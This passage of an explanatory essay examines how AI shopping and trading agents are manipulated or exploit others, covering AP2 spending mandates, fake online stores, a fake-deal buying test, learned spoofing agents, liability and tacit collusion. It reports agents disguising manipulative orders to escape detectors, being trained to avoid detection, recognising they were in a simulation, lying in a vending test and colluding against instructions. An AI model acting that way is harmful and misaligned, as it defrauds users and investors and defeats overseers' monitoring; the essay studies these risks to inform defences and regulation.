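An agent can also go wrong before the user signs a mandate. According to *Beyond the Mandate*, false product data or messages from other agents can lead it to prepare a mandate for something the user didn't intend to buy. If the user doesn't notice and signs it, every later check confirms the wrong purchase. The analysis lists 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight of them high for at least one of the five ways to deploy the protocol.

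A shop could more easily charge $99 if it knew the agent's spending limit was $100. AP2 sends the payment mandate to the credential provider and the payment processor, and the shop normally sees only the mandate about the goods. But a shop that acts as its own processor could learn the limit after the first sale. If the user has authorised monthly purchases, the shop could then raise the second month's price to just under the limit. The agent might also announce its limit, as the bicycle buyer's agent did in Project Deal.

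A lower spending limit reduces the loss but also rules out some good purchases. Suppose the shoes are worth $100 to the user, and the lowest price a shop would accept is equally likely to be $60 or $90. Under a $100 limit, a good agent pays that lowest price, while a gullible one pays $99. Under a $65 limit, the gullible agent pays only $65 if the shop would accept $60, but neither agent can buy the shoes if the shop's lowest price is $90.

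| Limit | User's average gain with a good agent | With a gullible agent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $25 | $1 |
| $65 | $20 | $17.50 |

The right limit therefore depends on how well the agent bargains, which the user may not know. A limit can also go out of date. If the user buys shoes elsewhere, the mandate works like a stale offer until it expires. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish, but an agent waiting for a price to fall may need weeks.

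Developers can define new kinds of limit in AP2. A mandate could, for example, forbid paying more than 10 per cent above the lowest price at three named shops. This would prevent the $99 sale if one of those shops charged $60. But the checker would have to collect those prices itself, because a manipulated agent could report false ones.

### What remains for a dispute

After the purchase, the mandates and receipts show what the user allowed, what the shop offered and what the agent bought. Anyone with access to all of them can recompute the hashes to check that they belong together.

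AP2 doesn't require the record to include the negotiation or the cheaper offers that the agent ignored. If a user complains about paying $99, the record contains signed proof that they consented but no evidence of how the shop persuaded the agent, so it may help the shop more than the user.

Donald Kossmann of Chargebacks911, which handles payment disputes, similarly warns in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* that a manipulated purchase can still appear "fully authorized and policy-compliant". He wants businesses to log why an agent chose a supplier. His company stands to gain from concern about disputes, but the $99 purchase shows that the problem is real.

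AP2 leaves others to decide how to resolve disputes and how long to keep the records. ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to save the instructions they gave the agent. A saved copy could matter if the user asked for "the best price under $100", because the mandate would preserve the $100 limit but not the request for the best price. A bank or court would still have to decide whether the agent's failure to follow that instruction entitles the user to a refund.

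### The banks' warning and the fake shops

On 22 September 2026, six banks warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of privacy. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reports that the banks worried about agents asking for card details and typing them into websites, or steering customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks wanted agents to disclose when they are involved in a purchase, and proposed more openness about how agents make decisions.

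PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that banks feared criminals would impersonate agents and merchants. The banks said liability is unclear and that dispute procedures leave out some of the companies involved. The warning, as reported, describes risks but gives no measured losses. Banks have a commercial interest in keeping customers on cards, although cards often offer better protection.

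The evidence about fake shops is more direct. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reported that Spokeo, a data company, had found 65 stores imitating the sites of 60 brands. Podqi, which monitors intellectual property infringement, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and other AI tools where to buy particular brands. More than 18 per cent of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. In one case, Perplexity described a fake Stussy store as the streetwear brand's official site.

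The 18 per cent figure counts answers rather than purchases, and it includes invalid and infringing sites as well as scams. It is still worrying, because an agent that trusts the wrong site when answering a question could also trust it when buying.

Most of this evidence concerns fraud by people, not exploitation by other agents. People build the fake shops, using AI to copy a brand's logo and product descriptions within hours, and shopping agents are among their targets. The criminals in the banks' warning are also people. None of this evidence shows how often one deployed agent exploits another.

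AP2 protects the user from a fake shop only if the list of permitted shops is right. If the user names the real Stussy store and its web address, a payment to a fake Stussy shop should fail. But if the agent finds the fake shop in a search and puts it on the list, the user may approve it without noticing. The fake shop's signature on the checkout would then prove only that nobody had altered its offer.

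A price limit doesn't protect against suspiciously cheap offers. In a test for Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, nine models chose Christmas presents from made-up listings. Half of the 6,156 shopping trips included one fake deal that cost about a fifth to a quarter as much as the other listings and had a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews. The table shows how often each company's models bought it.

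| Company | Top model | Middle model | Fast, cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 57% | 60% |
| Google | 16% | 50% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 22% | 48% | 39% |

The models bought the fake 65 per cent of the time when it was listed first and 34 per cent of the time otherwise, so position still affects at least some recent models. They wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, but bought the fake in 137 of those cases. They could have asked the user about these deals but never did. This was one author's simulation, and real shoppers' agents might check a seller elsewhere before paying.

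All these purchases were within the user's budget, so a maximum price would not have blocked them. AP2 also allows a minimum price, which would have blocked some. The fake candle cost $6 and the others cost $24 to $40, so a minimum of $20 would have stopped the purchase. That minimum would also have blocked a genuine bargain at $15, and a scammer who learned that buyers set such minimums could charge $21.

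## How each defence changes when the exploiter learns

A defence that stops a handwritten exploiter works until somebody rewrites the program. A learned exploiter can keep trying other methods and keep using whichever is profitable. This matters more for some defences than others, because each relies on a different fact about the exploiter.

| Defence | Works if the exploiter | What a learned exploiter may do |
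|---|---|---|
| Rules that remove the gain | has no other way to profit | Find a gain that the rule leaves open |
| Rules that hide information | can't work out what is hidden | Probe the market and infer it |
| Detection with penalties | resembles known offenders and loses more than it gains | Change its behaviour until it escapes detection |
| Reputation and mediation | needs its good name, or can profit only by breaking a deal | Cheat at the end, change names, or discourage deals |
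| Training the exposed agent | resembles the opponents used in training | Train against the finished agent |
| Law | has someone behind it who planned or knew of the offence | Break the rules without anyone having planned it |

### Taking away the gain

Byrd's spoofing experiment comes closest to comparing a defence that removes the means of exploitation with one that recognises exploitation, because it tested both on the same kind of learned agent. Traders who read the order book lost almost fifty times as much to the agents guided by a spoofing detector as to the agent that could not cancel orders. A ban on cancelling would be too crude for a real exchange, because market makers could not withdraw stale offers.

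Most rules remove only part of an exploiter's gain. A limit on an agent's prices, such as AP2's, still lets a persuasive counterparty take almost everything up to the limit. But the limit also holds against tactics nobody has thought of yet, so the principal knows the most a single trade can cost. Ng and Shen's mediator made trades safe, but hostile agents still did harm by making partners distrust each other.

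A new rule can also give exploiters a new opportunity. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a batch auction that divides scarce shares in proportion to the size of each order. Suppose 1,000 shares are on offer and two buyers each order 1,000 at the clearing price, so each gets 500. If one orders 3,000 instead, it gets 750. A learned agent could discover this just by varying its order size. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) argues that supervisors should therefore ask what behaviour a market's rules make profitable, as well as watching the agents.

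Learned exploiters aren't always fast, either. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic trading systems built on language models and found that the model's response time slowed all of them. The most widely used one needs more than four minutes per decision, while high-frequency traders act in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Such a system can't win a sniping race, but it might write a fast program that can. A batch auction would work against that program just as it does against one written by a person.

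In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the batch auction stopped protecting slow traders once Claude models supplied the forecasts. The models had no opportunity to adapt to the rule, so they can't have found a way around it. Batching more likely stopped helping because there was little harm left to correct. This is a reason to measure the harm before changing the rule, but it is little evidence of whether batching would still work against an exploiter that learns.

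Little other evidence exists to settle the question. Chen and colleagues report that *Artificial intelligence and financial markets* (2026), a European Central Bank discussion paper by Cartea, Colliard and others, calls designing rules for markets populated by AI agents important and largely unstudied. Some exchanges, including Cboe Europe, already run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, so researchers could compare how learned agents behave in each.

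### Hiding information and recognising tactics

Hiding information protects a market as long as uncovering it costs an exploiter more than it earns them. A spoofer could probe the cloaked order books described earlier, and one that learns could adjust its method as it traded. But it would need many attempts, so an exchange could slow it down by limiting how quickly each trader can post and cancel orders.

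An exploiter can learn more easily from a detector, because the detector's output shows how close a disguise is to working. Wang and Wellman's program used this kind of feedback to disguise manipulative orders as market making. A regulator can keep its detector secret, but a manipulator can train against a detector of its own and hope that the two respond to similar patterns.

Recognition sometimes works well. In Magentic Marketplace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all five of the sellers' manipulation tactics, but those sellers never changed their tactics when they failed. In the coffee market, some sellers that resisted familiar tactics gave in to strange ones.

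The evidence favours removing the gain from exploitation over recognising exploiters' tactics, though the support is narrow because Byrd's is the only experiment here that tried both on one kind of learned agent. A learner that adapts to a $100 limit can still take only $100, whereas one that gets past a detector may face no limit. However, a platform can remove a gain only if it can describe it in advance, which is easy for a price below cost and hard for a false claim about a scratched phone.

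### Reputation, mediators and trained agents

Ratings deter a seller only if it gives weight to later sales, and how much weight a learned seller gives them depends partly on its reward. If a developer scores an agent on this quarter's profit, the agent has no incentive to protect a rating that will affect sales only next quarter. The length of the reward period matters less when a mediator exchanges both sides' goods at once.

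Training the exposed agent helps most against the opponents it has trained with. GPT-OSS-120B drew rules from its own mistakes, and Karten and colleagues trained a used-car buyer, but in both cases the opponents didn't adapt. An exploiter that can practise against the finished agent has the advantage of moving last. Spooner and Savani avoided part of this problem by letting the market maker and its adversary learn together.

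A learning rule with low swap regret gives a stronger guarantee, because it caps the exploiter's long-run earnings however the exploiter learns. This makes it closer to defences that remove the exploiter's gain than to those that recognise a tactic. But the cap can be very high, so, like a loose spending limit, it may do little to limit exploitation.

### Manipulation that nobody planned

If a share costs $30 in one market and $32 in another, a program can buy in the first, sell in the second and make $2. Wellman (2016) describes a series of increasingly capable arbitrage programs. The simplest waits for such gaps, and a more capable one widens them by moving prices itself, for example by spoofing. It could learn to do this just by seeking more of the profit it already makes. Wellman and Rajan (2017), in *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents*, argue that as trading agents take more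 initiative, they need clearer legal and ethical boundaries that regulators can enforce.

The ban on spoofing in American futures markets shows how hard it is to tell exploitation from ordinary trading. The law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The definition includes intent because a market maker who withdraws a bid after bad news and a spoofer who withdraws one after it has misled other traders can send the exchange identical messages. The difference is whether they 	planned to cancel when they posted the bid. Under the futures regulator's guidance, recklessness is not enough to count as spoofing.

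With a handwritten program, investigators can look for this intent in the code or in the instructions to the programmer. A line that cancels an order whenever it is about to trade is hard to explain innocently. Byrd's learned agent had no such line, only a table of estimated rewards, and it posted and cancelled bids because doing so had been profitable. A firm that trained such an agent could truthfully say that it had trained the agent only to make a profit.

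A court might look for intent in the program itself. If the table made cancelling almost certain from the moment the agent posted a bid, one could say the agent meant to cancel. But courts punish people and companies, so someone would still have to decide whether the program's aim counts as theirs. An agent built on a language model may also leave written reasoning that reads like a plan. Andon Labs used such reasoning to separate lies from honest mistakes in its vending simulation. It would be less reliable as evidence in court, because the text may leave out what actually led to the action and a firm could choose not to record it.

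It may be better to consider what people at the firm knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew up to the time the contract was made. A similar approach to spoofing would catch a firm that noticed what its agent was doing and let it continue, but it would also give firms a reason not to check on their agents. American regulators can partly address this by charging registered firms with failing to supervise their trading, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to spoof.

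Causation is a further obstacle to liability. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, argue that opaque trading programs can undermine the two traditional tests for liability, intent and causation. Suppose one program's bid leads a second to raise its price, and a third buys in response to the second. Even with complete records, it may be unclear how much of the price rise the first program caused.

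### Who should answer for the agent

The simplest proposal is to hold the deployer (the firm or person who uses the agent) responsible. The deployer receives the profit and can switch the agent off. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) takes this approach to contracts. It was written by UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, for countries to adopt. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 attributes a program's action to the person who uses it, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny that attribution.

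Article 8 gives some protection when an agent malfunctions. A counterparty may lose the right to rely on an action if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew or should have known that. This rule is fairly close to Lord Mance's view in the Singapore case.

Article 7 of the Model Law applies between the parties to a contract, so it wouldn't help an investor misled by a spoofer they never traded with. It also leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other laws, so attributing an action to a firm doesn't settle whether the action was a crime. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms that businesses could put in their own contracts, but the European Law Institute had not approved them as of the May draft.

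Regulators also favour holding deployers responsible. According to RegAlert's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the Dutch markets regulator AFM said in April that firms remain fully accountable for what their AI does. But the European Systemic Risk Board (2025) describes legal responsibility for AI actions as untested.

Deployer liability works less well when the deployer can't examine the agent. A trading firm can demand tests and hire people to run them. The participants in Anthropic's Project Deal had no say in their agents' deals, so it would be harsh to blame one of them for a false claim their agent made. The developer can more easily find a fault that affects every copy of an agent. Azzutti (2024), in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, considers what trading regulation could learn from the EU's AI Act, which places many of its duties on developers. It would be sensible to hold developers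 liable for faults they could have found in testing, and deployers for the instructions they give and the warnings they ignore, though the two would no doubt dispute which kind of fault caused a given loss.

### Testing agents and judging effects

Regulators can enforce a duty to test without proving what anyone intended. In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl propose that regulators cover the whole life of a trading system, not only its conduct in the market. EU rules already require trading firms to test their algorithms and assess themselves every year. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* reports that the AFM wants this year's assessments to focus partly on machine learning. The EU's markets authority, ESMA, sent national regulators a briefing on supervising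 algorithmic trading in February 2026, according to ICMA's *Artificial intelligence regulatory developments tracker*.

The law could offer a defence to firms that test properly. Poelzig and Dittrich (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, explore a "compliance by design" defence for people and companies whose AI trades on inside information. Extending it to spoofing would encourage testing, but the choice of test would matter a lot. Byrd's agents would have passed a test based on the detector's score but failed one based on other traders' losses.

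That is an argument for judging manipulation by its effects. EU market-abuse law already does so in part, since it covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A trader can defend such orders by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. The law needs some such defence because an honest investor who places a large order and then changes her mind also moves the price. A regulator might therefore look for a pattern over many days. If an agent's large bids almost never trade, and it regularly sells just after posting them, the firm should have to explain why.

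Even a good standard won't deter manipulation much if enforcement is weak. If an agent makes $20,000 a day by misleading others and its firm has a 1 in 20 chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $400,000 for each day of manipulation to make it unprofitable. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* gives reasons to doubt that EU enforcement makes offenders bear the costs of their conduct, including the fragmentation of European markets and the ability of manipulation to cross borders.

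Regulators elsewhere have been slow to introduce new rules. The American securities regulator proposed AI rules in 2023 and withdrew them in 2025, according to Oninvest's *Collusion of robots*. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned about AI agents in financial markets in June 2026 but proposed no specific rules, according to The Next Web (2026). There may still be time to write rules, since FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), an industry review, describes the use of more advanced AI in financial markets as being at a relatively early stage.

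### What makes a learned exploiter easier to control

A developer can test a learned agent in ways that would be impossible with a person. The developer can copy the agent, run the same market session with and without it, measure what every other trader gained or lost, and repeat the session with a different opponent or a larger budget. Wellman suggested building public arbitrage programs that search for opportunities but never trade, to give early warning of what private ones might be finding.

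These tests may not show how an agent will behave with real money, since some Claude models in Vending-Bench worked out that they were in a simulation. An agent that keeps learning after release can also drift from the behaviour the developer tested. The developer could stop it learning between tests, but it would then adapt more slowly to genuine changes in the market.

A developer can also change a learned agent's goal by adding a penalty to its reward. Byrd's penalty greatly reduced the behaviour that his detector recognised as spoofing, without anyone having to catch the agent in a real market. The penalty applies every time the agent shows the penalised behaviour in training, so the agent can't gamble on escaping it as a trader might gamble on escaping a fine. In Byrd's experiment, the penalty also cut the agent's daily profit by about two-thirds, so a firm whose rivals have no such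 penalty would be tempted to weaken it.

Both advantages depend on a developer who wants to prevent manipulation. In WatersTechnology's *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, Wellman predicts that people who already manipulate markets will use AI to do it better. They can run the same tests to find out which tactics work, and train an agent to hide well by penalizing it for being detected.

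### When two learners collude instead

Two agents that learn and meet repeatedly may not exploit each other. If one exploits a weakness in the other, the other has a reason to change, and the gain may disappear. Customers who trade only occasionally are slower to respond, so both agents may gain at their expense.

Suppose two market makers share 100 trades a day and each earns $1 per trade, or $50 a day. If one offers slightly better prices, it gets all 100 trades and makes nearly $100. The other then cuts its own prices, and from the next day competition leaves both with nothing. If each values tomorrow's profit at γ times today's, holding back is worth more than undercutting when

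$$\frac{50}{1-\gamma} \ge 100, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The agents don't have to do this calculation if they have enough experience of price cuts followed by bad days. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Calvano and others in which simple learning programs consistently settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found something similar among simulated speculators, who traded on private information less aggressively than competitors normally would and so kept prices from moving against them. The paper identifies two ways this can happen. Agents may learn to answer a rival's aggressive trading with their own, as in the example. Or, without any threat or anything resembling a plan, several may give up on aggressive trading after a few unlucky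 losses and never try it often enough to discover their mistake.

Agents that make the same mistake don't always profit from it. An ECB bulletin from May 2026 describes simulated fund investors that learned to withdraw their money too readily, because each default made staying invested look worse. They moved together, but unlike colluding sellers, they did not reach the outcome that was best for them.

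Collusion isn't inevitable. Chen and colleagues cite a mathematical result that learning agents can sustain anything from fierce competition to full collusion, depending on the strategies they settle on. In Vending-Bench Arena, some agents agreed on prices and then undercut each other, and the newer ones refused to collude. The design of an auction or platform can influence whether agents collude. Instructions may not be enough to prevent it, since language-model agents in a 2026 paper cited by Chen and colleagues tacitly colluded even when told not to. The paper recommends certifying agents before they make market decisions.

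The legal problem resembles the one with spoofing, because competition law usually requires an agreement and these agents may never have made one. Goldstein (2026) suggests that regulators may need to change their approach to competition when the players aren't human. In *Alvaro Cartea on collusion within trading algos*, Cartea predicts that such collusion would benefit market makers and hurt ordinary investors. Market makers would have no losses to report, and an investor would see only a slightly worse price.
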